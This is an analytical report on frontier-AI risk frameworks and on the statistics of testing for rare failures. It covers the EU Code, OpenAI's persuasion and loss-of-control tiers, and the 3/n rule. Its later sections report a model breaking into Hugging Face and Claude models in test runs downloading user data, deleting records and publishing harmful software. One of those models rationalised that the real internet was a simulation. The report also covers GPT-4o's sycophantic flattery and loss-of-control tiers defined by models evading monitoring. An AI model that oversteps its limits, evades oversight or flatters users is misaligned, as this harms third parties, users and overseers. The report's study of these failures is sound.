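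Companies must also leave a safety margin when they apply their criteria. Suppose a company decides that a model becomes unacceptable once novices using it can complete half the steps of a dangerous laboratory procedure. If testers record 45%, the model is below the limit, but a better prompt or a later upgrade might take it over. The margin has to allow for capability gains after the test, evaluations that missed some of the model's abilities, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and safeguards that users might bypass. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. A company can hardly tell how far a model is below the limit without a scale for the danger, so the margin for manipulation also depends on the missing tier.

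In Recital (g) of the Code, signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle, especially where missing or poor data "does not yet permit a complete assessment". When companies identify risks, they should therefore consider where current trends in adoption and research are heading. This helps them list a danger before anyone has good measurements of it. The recital doesn't require companies to assume the worst when they decide whether to release a model, and it guides the interpretation of the Code's measures without adding a new one.

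The list of four dangers will also become outdated. An official list keeps a danger from being dropped because it is hard to measure, but someone still has to notice new dangers. In the same Future of Life Institute copy, the drafting chairs recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. They worried that the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees the Code, had nobody assigned to watch for developments in frontier AI.

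### Where the two approaches meet

OpenAI signed the Code, so it needed a document that covered all four risks. In May 2026 it published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is both its public summary for the EU and its framework under a California law on advanced AI. OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework remains "the foundation" of its approach and that the new document applies the relevant parts to legal duties.

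The threshold for harm is much lower here. Systemic risk includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The same company therefore uses two definitions of severe harm, with economic thresholds that differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

| Danger | OpenAI, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | EU Code, 2025 | OpenAI, 2026, for regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
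| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked | Must assess | Three tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research | Must assess | In scope, but the upper tiers are written around biological and chemical threats |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tracked | Must assess | Three tiers |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked, under autonomy | Tracked | Must assess, under loss of control | Part of the loss-of-control tiers |
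| Other loss of control | Partly tracked, under autonomy and persuasion | Research | Must assess | Three tiers, "exploratory" |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Tracked, four levels | Dropped | Must assess | In scope, no levels described |

The nuclear row is easy to overlook because the regulators' category combines four types of weapon under one full set of tiers. But the second tier concerns known biological or chemical threats, and the examples in the third are biological. OpenAI repeatedly says that it can't fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. Like elections in AILuminate, nuclear weapons are included in the category but have no test of their own.

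At the second tier of loss of control, a model does the work of an expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade several methods of detection. Testers can check for this, at least roughly, by telling a model to hide flaws in software and seeing whether expert reviewers find them. The third tier is harder to test for because it is defined partly by monitoring that "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control". If monitoring found no evasion, that would be weak evidence that a model was below this tier, since a model that had reached it could produce the same result.

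OpenAI covers manipulation in a short paragraph, with no table and no description of what a model at any level could do. It calls its approach "exploratory" and says the tier may change substantially. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, but is "still in the early stages" of working out how to assess manipulation. It argues that many manipulation risks are better handled by measures such as monitoring after release than by testing the model beforehand.

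The argument suits OpenAI's examples, which are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. An influence operation needs many messages and often many accounts, so investigators have patterns to look for. The Code's definition is wider. It includes high-stakes decision-makers and specifically mentions long exchanges in which people don't realise they are being influenced. If a chatbot gradually distorted a minister's judgement in private, there would be no network of fake accounts to find. User feedback may not help either, since Sharma and colleagues found that users gave higher approval to conversations with potential to distort beliefs. This kind of monitoring also works only while the company runs the model itself, and it finds manipulation after it has begun.

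### Does naming a danger count as assessing it?

There is a reasonable argument that listing a danger is useful even when it can't be measured well. Setting a risk tier is only one part of assessment under the Code. A company that names manipulation also has to write scenarios, collect evidence, watch for misuse and report to the AI Office, none of which is required for a danger that is off the list. A qualitative judgement by people who know the subject can be worth more than a precise score on a poor test, and a made-up threshold could do harm by giving a model a pass it hadn't earned. On this view, OpenAI has been candid about the state of the science, and the label "exploratory" is more useful to readers than a table of confident ratings would be.

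The opposing argument is that companies need tiers to decide before release whether each risk is acceptable. Measure 4.2 allows them to proceed only if it is, and without a threshold, no result could stop a release. Measure 1.1 also requires companies to describe the safeguards they would need at each tier and to forecast when a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far. They can do neither without tiers. The drafters also appear to have expected companies to claim that some risks don't suit tiers, since they wrote an exemption for such risks but excluded these four from it.

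The second argument is the stronger reading of the Code. Naming manipulation meets the duty to identify it, and monitoring meets part of the duty to analyse it, but a paragraph that defines no levels doesn't set a measurable tier. This doesn't establish that OpenAI is in breach, because the published document is only a summary. Under Measure 1.4, the AI Office receives the full, unredacted framework, which may contain a tier that the public can't see. If it does, regulators can check OpenAI's assessment of manipulation, but users and outside researchers have to trust it.

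Other companies face the same problem as OpenAI. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI among the signatories, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Those whose models fall under that chapter have accepted the same four risks and the same demand for measurable tiers. Meta is not on the list, although OpenAI credits Meta's framework as one inspiration for its own five criteria. OpenAI also cites Anthropic's policy as a parallel for its reports on capabilities and safeguards. Because companies borrow from one another, a workable manipulation tier from any of them could spread quickly, but so could the practice of leaving that tier blank.

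### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had Critical cyber capabilities under its Preparedness Framework. In recent testing, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

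OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August. OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach broader than its current framework and that it would "evolve" the framework, but it gave no date. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and other press coverage described this as a rewrite already in progress.

The changes OpenAI had made by then mostly concern how models behave during training. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools. It also requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Previously it had concentrated monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports,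 citing the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that OpenAI had not monitored the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. Ranking dangers in advance saves effort, but in this case the mistaken ranking left the model without the monitoring that could have revealed the mistake.

Version 2 had anticipated a revision before any model reached Critical, but the designation came first. On 1 September, OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, using the same two conditions as the 2025 document, and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI had halted development only in part, pausing some training for two weeks and holding back a large training run until 28 August, while smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls.

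In November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards from research to release. A third version of the Preparedness Framework does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. In its August statement, OpenAI promised a framework that better reflects future models and the environments they work in, and did not mention persuasion.

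## Does leaving failures out always make a system look safer?

Leaving failures out doesn't always make a system look safer. Omitting a failure class can only reduce a total of expected harm, but it can raise or lower an average pass rate. When OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of dangers, its account of severe harm got shorter, but we can't tell from that alone whether its models would have done better or worse on persuasion than on the remaining dangers.

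### Adding up harm

Total risk is the expected harm from each failure class, added together:

total risk = sum over all classes of (exposure × failure rate × severity)

None of the three factors can be negative, so each class either adds to the total or leaves it unchanged. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot has a million conversations a month. Customers ask about drug combinations in 10,000 of them, and the bot gets one in 2,000 wrong, which makes 5 dangerous answers. In the other 990,000, it gives one rude answer per 1,000 conversations, or 990 rude answers. If the chain counts a dangerous answer as equal to 1,000 rude ones, the total is 5,990, but a team that never tests drug questions would report 990.

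A smaller total may be more accurate if the dropped class is one where the judge flags many harmless replies, because the measured total may already have been too high. The rule also applies only to a sum, not to an average such as the total divided by the number of conversations covered.

Engineers have worked with sums like this for decades. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk as a set of triplets (a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences) and extended the definition to include uncertainty and completeness. The sum leaves out any scenario that nobody wrote down, a problem the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls "completeness uncertainty". In a draft of its guidance on nuclear plants, the term covers both phenomena that nobody has recognised and known factors that analysts have no agreed method for assessing. Manipulation by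 a chatbot is arguably a factor of the second kind. The NRC suggests in its revised guidance that completeness uncertainty be addressed through a programme of monitoring, feedback and corrective action.

### Averaging pass rates

Let *w* be the share of classes that the evaluator left out, *M* the average pass rate of the measured classes, and *O* the average pass rate that the omitted classes would have had. The full average is (1 − *w*) × *M* + *w* × *O*. Subtract that from the reported figure, *M*, and what remains is the error:

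distortion = *w* × (*M* − *O*)

The reported score is therefore too high only if the omitted classes fail more often than the measured ones.

Suppose there are ten relevant classes and the evaluator tests eight, which pass 98% of the time on average. If the two omitted classes would have passed 70% of the time, the full average is 0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 70 = 92.4%, so the reported 98% is 5.6 points too high. The failure rate is 7.6%, nearly four times the 2% that the reported figure implies.

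Now suppose the system would have passed 99.9% of the tests in the two omitted classes. The full average is then 98.4%, so leaving them out made the system look slightly worse. The calculation is the same whether the one failure in 1,000 is a tasteless joke or working instructions for a nerve agent. An evaluator who worries about nerve agents and adds a test for them to the average would therefore publish a higher score.

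A score near the top of the scale can be too high by much more than it can be too low. In this example, leaving out the two classes can make the score at most 0.4 points too low, if they never fail, but up to 19.6 points too high, if they always do.

Whether omitting a class of failures makes a system look safer or less safe than it is probably depends on why the class was omitted. Developers have little reason to train against a failure that nobody tests for, so systems may well fail more often in a class that test designers skipped for convenience than in the classes they included. Nuclear weapons may be an exception, since developers already train their models to refuse requests about them.

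### What severity weights change

Weighting failures by severity seems like the obvious fix. In this example, each of the eight measured classes has a weight of 1, each of the two omitted classes has a weight of 100, and all ten classes come up equally often. The harm points below are for 1,000 uses in each class, and each failure adds points equal to its weight.

| The two severe classes | Simple average | Severity-weighted average | Harm points |
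|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 98% | 98% | 160 |
| Included, passing 70% | 92.4% | 71.1% | 60,160 |
| Included, passing 99.9% | 98.4% | 99.8% | 360 |

When the severe classes pass only 70% of the time, the weighted average drops sharply, as it should. But when they pass 99.9% of the time, it rises to 99.8% even though the harm more than doubles. The severe classes carry 200 of the 208 units of weight, so the average moves almost all the way to their pass rate. In the formula, the weights raise *w* from 20% to 96%, which makes the distortion larger but doesn't change its direction, because the severe classes still pass more often than the others.

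The harm points behave as one would want because nobody divides them by the weights, but somebody has to defend those weights. For their trial benchmark on teenagers and mental health, Yu and colleagues took four action levels from a clinical assessment and asked experts to turn them into weights. The resulting weights were 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so the worst level counts ten times as much as the mildest level with a nonzero weight. That seems reasonable within one subject, but a scale covering both a rude reply and a mass poisoning would need a far wider range.

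### How much a clean test proves

So far, we have assumed that the failure rates are known. For a rare failure, the evaluator usually has no rate to use, because the failure never occurred in testing.

If a system fails with probability *p* on each test, the chance of *n* tests in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*) to the power of *n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance is only 5%. That value is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded their fellow surgeons of this rule when some were claiming no deaths or complications after keyhole operations, and recommended it for *n* above 30. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a complication can claim, with 95% confidence, a complication rate of no more than about 1%.

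The 95% means that if the true rate were above 3/*n*, a run with no failures would happen less than one time in twenty. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 3/*n*, which would also depend on what one had reason to believe beforehand. Papers differ in how they calculate the bound. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided version, which at 95% confidence allows only a 2.5% chance that the upper bound is too low and gives about 3.7/*n* for the same run.

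Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to AI safety benchmarks. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a perfect result bounds the failure rate at 0.57%, or about one in 174. Kaur also calculated how often tests of various sizes would miss a failure altogether:

| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
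|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

If a failure happens once in 100 tries, 299 tests are enough to keep the chance of missing it below 5%, and seven of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed are at least that large. If it happens once in 1,000 tries, an evaluator needs about 3,000 tests to stay below 5%, but the largest of the eight sets has only 2,100.

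A failure with a probability of 1 in 100,000 has about a 1% chance of showing up in 1,000 tests, but it would happen about 10,000 times in a billion uses. People send language models billions of queries every day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026). If 1,000 tests turn up no failures, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, which could still mean up to 3 million failures in a billion uses. To have a 95% chance of seeing the 1-in-100,000 failure at least once, the evaluator would need about 300,000 tests.

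Claims of improvement are harder still to support. Suppose a developer says that a new model has cut a failure rate from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, and an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that this is true. By Kaur's figures, 520 prompts without a failure should raise that chance only to about 56%. Comparing two models directly takes many tests even when the failure is fairly common. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%, an evaluator would need about 3,700 prompts for each model.

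### A bound is not an estimate

Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and let a barely tested class make a system look far worse than it is. Suppose a system passes 1,000 clean tests in each of ten classes. Each class's failure rate has a bound of 0.3%, and adding the ten bounds gives 3% for the sum of the rates. But the system has passed all 10,000 tests, and the proper 95% bound on that sum is only 0.3%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* identifies as a key shortcoming of the rule that combining the bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the 5% level intended.

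Using an upper bound as the estimate for a failure can overstate risk more when the failure is severe. A class with a weight of a million and a bound of 0.3% adds 3,000 points to a risk sum, even if the failure never happens. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using upper bounds to be conservative may backfire when the numbers go into later decisions. It recommends instead that analysts put everything they know into the estimate and carry its full uncertainty into those decisions.

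Drug companies meet the same problem with side effects that doctors report only after a medicine goes on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that, under regulatory guidance, companies should assign a frequency using the 3/*n* rule rather than the number of reports. For the same drug, the rule gives 1% if nobody in a trial of 300 patients had the reaction, and 0.1% if nobody in a trial of 3,000 did.

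### When tests aren't independent

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the tests are independent and come from the same distribution. Tests in AI benchmarks are often not independent, because designers build many prompts from a few templates. The trial version of AILuminate had 43,090 prompts but only 725 underlying sentence fragments. If a system answered every prompt safely, the rule would give a bound of 0.007%. But if the system's behaviour depended only on the fragment, not the wording around it, the evaluator would in effect have run 725 tests, and the bound would be 0.4%, about sixty times higher.

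Real benchmarks fall somewhere in between. Statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in a family and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts give about as much information as 294 independent ones. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends modeling the clustering directly for the final bound.

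*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) provides direct evidence that failures cluster. It took three replies to each prompt from several models. One model failed in about 32% of its replies. If those failures had been spread evenly over the prompts, about a third of the prompts would have produced three clean replies, but about two-thirds did. A few prompts failed every time. Three replies to one prompt therefore give less information about the overall failure rate than single replies to three prompts. However, asking the same question thousands of times can reveal the query risk of a prompt that looked safe at first, as Angell and colleagues found.

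Even the unit of counting can be unclear. Kaur points to Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a reply that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. Counted per prompt, that gives a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and didn't report how many were harmful, so nobody outside the company can work out the rate per reply, which matters more to users.

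The second assumption fails when the test prompts differ from what people type. Kaur compared prompts from two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. A clean result on one set of prompts puts no upper limit on the failure rate for another unless there is reason to expect similar results on both. Kaur adds that the real queries came from ordinary users, so the benchmarks might still resemble what attackers send.

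### Why testing alone can't establish extreme reliability

Long before chatbots, aviation regulators wanted critical aircraft systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. This target is less extreme than it sounds, because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a given system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

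In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test such a system. With a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, it would fail on average about once every 10 billion hours. Observing one failure would take about 1.14 million years of testing with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. One failure would still be too few for a reliable estimate.

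Littlewood and Strigini asked how much confidence a clean record justifies. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, they showed that after a failure-free period *t*₀, the chance of surviving a further period *t* is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, then based on that record alone, it has an even chance of running for another 1,000. If we count prompts instead of hours, a chatbot that has passed 1,000 tests has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting through the next billion uses without a failure. Greater confidence requires other evidence, such as a record of similar products, and Littlewood and Strigini found that such evidence usually supports only modest claims.

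One popular shortcut was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let them vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli objected that no feasible test can confirm independence. In the best-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found many more shared failures than independence would predict, probably because some inputs are hard for everybody. The same objection applies to multiplying the failure rate of a language model by that of its safety filter. If each fails once in 1,000 tries, the product is one in a million, but both might fail on the same request, such as one in an obscure language.

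Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive few inputs and need little time to test each one. An engineer can test such a system far faster than real time. If a system receives one input a month and each takes a tenth of a second to test, the million years of testing would take only 16 days. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so the exception was of little use to NASA. Chatbots come closer to qualifying, because evaluators can run thousands of copies at once, and a test of 300,000 prompts is large but feasible.

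In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back on their argument and found that faster computers had made much longer tests feasible, so the doubt had shifted to the equipment that runs the tests and to the "oracle" that decides whether each output is correct. For a chatbot, the oracle is the judge. When a failure is rare, the judge's false alarms can far outnumber the real cases, as with the psychosis detector. If the judge misses half of the real failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after a run with no detected failures doubles from 3/*n* to 6/*n*.

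They also complained that other writers had wrongly said they set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, below which no test could demonstrate a failure rate. The lowest rate that testing can demonstrate depends on the system, the budget and the confidence required.

### Weighting failures by how often people ask

To fill in the exposure term of the risk sum, Yu and colleagues suggest using records of real chats:

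calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence is the share of real queries that fall into a category. The prevalence figures come from WildChat, a collection of about a million user conversations, and the refusal rates come from AIR 2024. The earlier figures for self-harm and hate come from the formula, but two other rows in the same table, for violence and sexual content, don't match it.

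| Category | Prevalence | Refusal rate as printed | Result as printed | Recalculated from the printed rate | Using the appendix's refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 97.8% | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Hate | 0.14% | 95.1% | 0.00007 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 80.6% | 0.0115 | 0.0015 | 0.0012 |
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 84.8% | 0.0012 | 0.0090 | 0.0115 |

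The fuller results in the paper's appendix explain the mismatch. They give a refusal rate of 84.8% for violence and 80.6% for sexual content, so the refusal rates and results for these two rows both appear to be swapped in the main table. In the printed table, violence has the largest exposure by a factor of ten, but the largest is really sexual content. Yu and colleagues' broader point still holds, because categories with similar refusal rates differ greatly in how often users meet a failure.

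But prevalence weights alone make rare classes count for almost nothing. With the corrected figures, the model would fail to refuse about 1,280 harmful requests in every 100,000 queries, and only about 1 of them would concern self-harm. Dropping self-harm entirely would change the total by less than 0.1%. Self-harm would count as much as sexual content only if each self-harm failure were about 1,000 times as severe. Even a scale on which the worst failures count ten times as much as the mildest, like the one for teenagers' mental health, would give self-harm very little effect on the total.

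Prevalence is also hardest to measure for the rarest requests. If nobody in WildChat's million conversations had asked for help with a particular weapon, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 requests per million under the 3/*n* rule. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is not a representative sample and offer their figures only as rough illustrations.

A separate example, about copyright, adds severity to the calculation. It multiplies GPT-4 Turbo's failure rate on requests for protected text that use a jailbreak (0.6%) by the share of queries that look like jailbreaks (about 1%), the chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit (about 0.2%), 3.65 million queries a year and a typical award of $31,591. The expected cost is roughly $10,000 a year for a medium-sized platform. Across the range of awards considered, from $345 to $2.9 million, it runs from about $150 to about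 $1.3 million a year.

The typical award is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to rare, very large awards. Expected cost requires the ordinary average, which would be about 13 times higher if awards follow a bell curve on that scale. A risk sum can therefore understate harm even when it includes every class of failure, if its severity figure describes a typical failure and a few extreme ones cause most of the damage.

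### Training against the failures that someone measures

Developers keep training their models between tests, but they can only train against failures that somebody has noticed. In the ten-class example, suppose that training raises the published score, which covers the eight measured classes, from 98% to 99.5%. If the two omitted classes stay at 70%, the full average rises from 92.4% to 93.6%, a gain of 1.2 points compared with 1.5 for the published score. If the omitted classes slip to 60%, the full average falls to 91.6% even though the published score rises. If the training also raises the omitted classes to 90%, the full average reaches 97.6%, and the gap between it and the published score shrinks from 5.6 points to 1.9.

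Training may not carry over fully to the omitted classes of failure. Kaur cites attacks that get past a model's refusals by putting a request in the past tense, in another language or in code. These attacks suggest that models partly learn to refuse certain wordings rather than harmful requests in general. Yu and colleagues invoke Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it, and warn that systems optimised for expected risks often remain vulnerable to unexpected ones. These points do not show that the omitted classes get worse, and how often they do is an open question.

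Within a measured class, the frequent failures are repaired first. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with test data from a command and control system whose programmers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The remaining faults rarely caused failures. In some large systems, about a third of all faults caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures would give much confidence that it hadn't.

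Training a language model is much less precise than fixing a line of code, so the comparison is loose. But a failure that happens once in 100,000 tries has a 99% chance of not appearing in a 1,000-prompt test, so a developer who works from that test will probably have no example of it to train on. Developers can check how well training carries over to other attacks by leaving some families of attack out of it. Kaur recommends publishing the success rate of these held-out attacks alongside the usual score. If they succeed much more often than the attacks used in training, the model has probably improved less than its score suggests.

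## What has happened when a failure was not tested for, or was tested too little?

A model that refuses a harmful request once may comply if asked again, but most safety tests use each request only once. To see how much this matters, Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, to five fairly small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The requests were blunt and used no jailbreaks. One was for instructions on writing an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details.

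Each model first gave one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next word. It then gave 10,000 answers per request, choosing words at random according to their probabilities. A language model trained for the purpose judged all the answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
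| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the count rose from about 5 requests to about 232. More testing also changed which of two models looked safer. In a smaller comparison, with 100 answers to each of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 11% of the requests and Qwen2.5-7B to 17%, but after about 1,000 answers per request, Qwen looked safer. This would happen if Qwen fails fairly often on a smaller set of requests, while Llama fails very rarely on a larger set.

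### Are the repeated-sampling figures reliable?

The 74.0% is the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer, not the share of answers that were harmful. Llama-3.1-8B gave 3.13 million answers, so if each of those 232 requests had drawn exactly one harmful answer, the failure rate per answer would be about one in 13,500. The real rate is almost certainly higher, since some requests drew a harmful answer within the first hundred tries, but it could still be far below 1%. Few people would make the same request 10,000 times, but an attacker with a simple script might, and thousands of users could together make a similar number of tries by asking once each.

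The judge's errors are a bigger worry. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would be excellent for most purposes. But with 10,000 answers per request, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model never failed.

Angell and colleagues count an answer as harmful only if their judge scores it 0.75 or more on a five-step scale from 0 to 1. They acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, but they report no human check of the flagged answers. In one borderline example, which scored exactly 0.75, the model was asked about making a fake ID. It warned that this is illegal, then began to list general steps "for educational purposes". Their method for estimating rare failures with fewer samples mostly agrees with the long runs, but it relies on the same judge, so the agreement doesn't show whether the judge's scores are right.

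Olmo-3-7B's results provide a rough check. It was given the same requests, and the same judge flagged answers to only 17.9% of them. If the judge makes false alarms at the same rate for every model, that rate is at most about one in 50,000, and false alarms could explain at most 17.9 points of Llama's 74.0%. Most of the increase would then be real. But the judge may well make more mistakes on models that write many half-refusals like the one about the fake ID. The large increase is therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentages. A person could probably remove much of the remaining doubt by reading a few hundred of the flagged answers.

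The percentages are also a poor guide to the leading products of 2026. Angell and colleagues left out reasoning models and longer conversations because testing them would have required too much computing.

Questions with a single right answer mostly avoid the problem of the judge. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

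Some drop is unavoidable, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The researchers also chose starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so models should fail more often here than on easy questions in general. The exam also tests ability rather than safety. But the results do show that the difference between single-try and consistent performance persists in much stronger models than those in the StrongREJECT experiment.

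### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company had no release test for this behaviour, so asking each test question more often would not have helped.

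OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) sets out how the company had checked the update.

| Check before release | What it covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good, but no release test tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health | The update went ahead, and flattery of ordinary users lay largely outside these tests |
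| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaves in practice | Some testers felt that the model was slightly off |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's Model Spec explicitly discourages it. Its researchers were also working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but OpenAI had not yet made that work part of its release process. In hands-on testing, the expert testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, as some were more concerned about changes in the model's tone and style.

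OpenAI therefore had to choose whether to act on good numbers or on a vague unease. It released the update because the trial users liked it, and a week later it called the decision "the wrong call".

User ratings were a particularly poor check on this update. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward in training, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user trial then relied partly on the same kind of rating, so a flattering model would do well in both training and the trial. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, but it fits the later finding by Sharma and colleagues that users tend to approve of conversations that could distort their beliefs.

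The failure surfaced quickly because it was common and many people were exposed to it. OpenAI's first notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. Two days of early usage data and user feedback convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. An equally harmful failure in one conversation out of 100,000 could have lasted much longer. The audience figure measures exposure, not the number of people harmed, and OpenAI's longer account gives no rate of sycophantic replies before or after the update.

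Afterwards, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It also promised that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could block a launch. Until then, it had used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to block launches.

OpenAI committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or testers' judgement alone, even when user trials look good. This rule accepts less precise evidence than the "measurable" criterion in its Preparedness Framework of the same year. A personality problem can now stop a release even if nobody can score it precisely, while the framework sets no threshold for mass persuasion.

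### Cybersecurity tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own test records for anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems. Anthropic found a seventh in August. Its longer assessment, published in September, groups the seven runs into four incidents.

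In all seven runs, the exercise was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models in their prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. Anthropic had also left off the safeguards that normally block such activity, as is usual in capability tests.

- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target, which had a similar name. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it, and went on to download user data and delete records.
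- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library, where 15 outside systems installed it, and then entered a real security company's database.
- An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated organisation's system, then stopped when it realised that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

The exercises were designed to measure whether a model could find the hidden information, and they did not score whether it left uninvolved people alone. Anthropic separately audits its models for misaligned behaviour before release, but that audit gave no warning of anything this severe.

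Anthropic attributes the behaviour to recklessness, a willingness to do harm in order to finish a task, and to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. Mythos 5, for example, kept concluding that the real internet was a simulation. Neither tendency was new, and Anthropic had already published milder examples, including a model that convinced itself to fix prices in a business simulation. But Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely, and it had never tested models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits.

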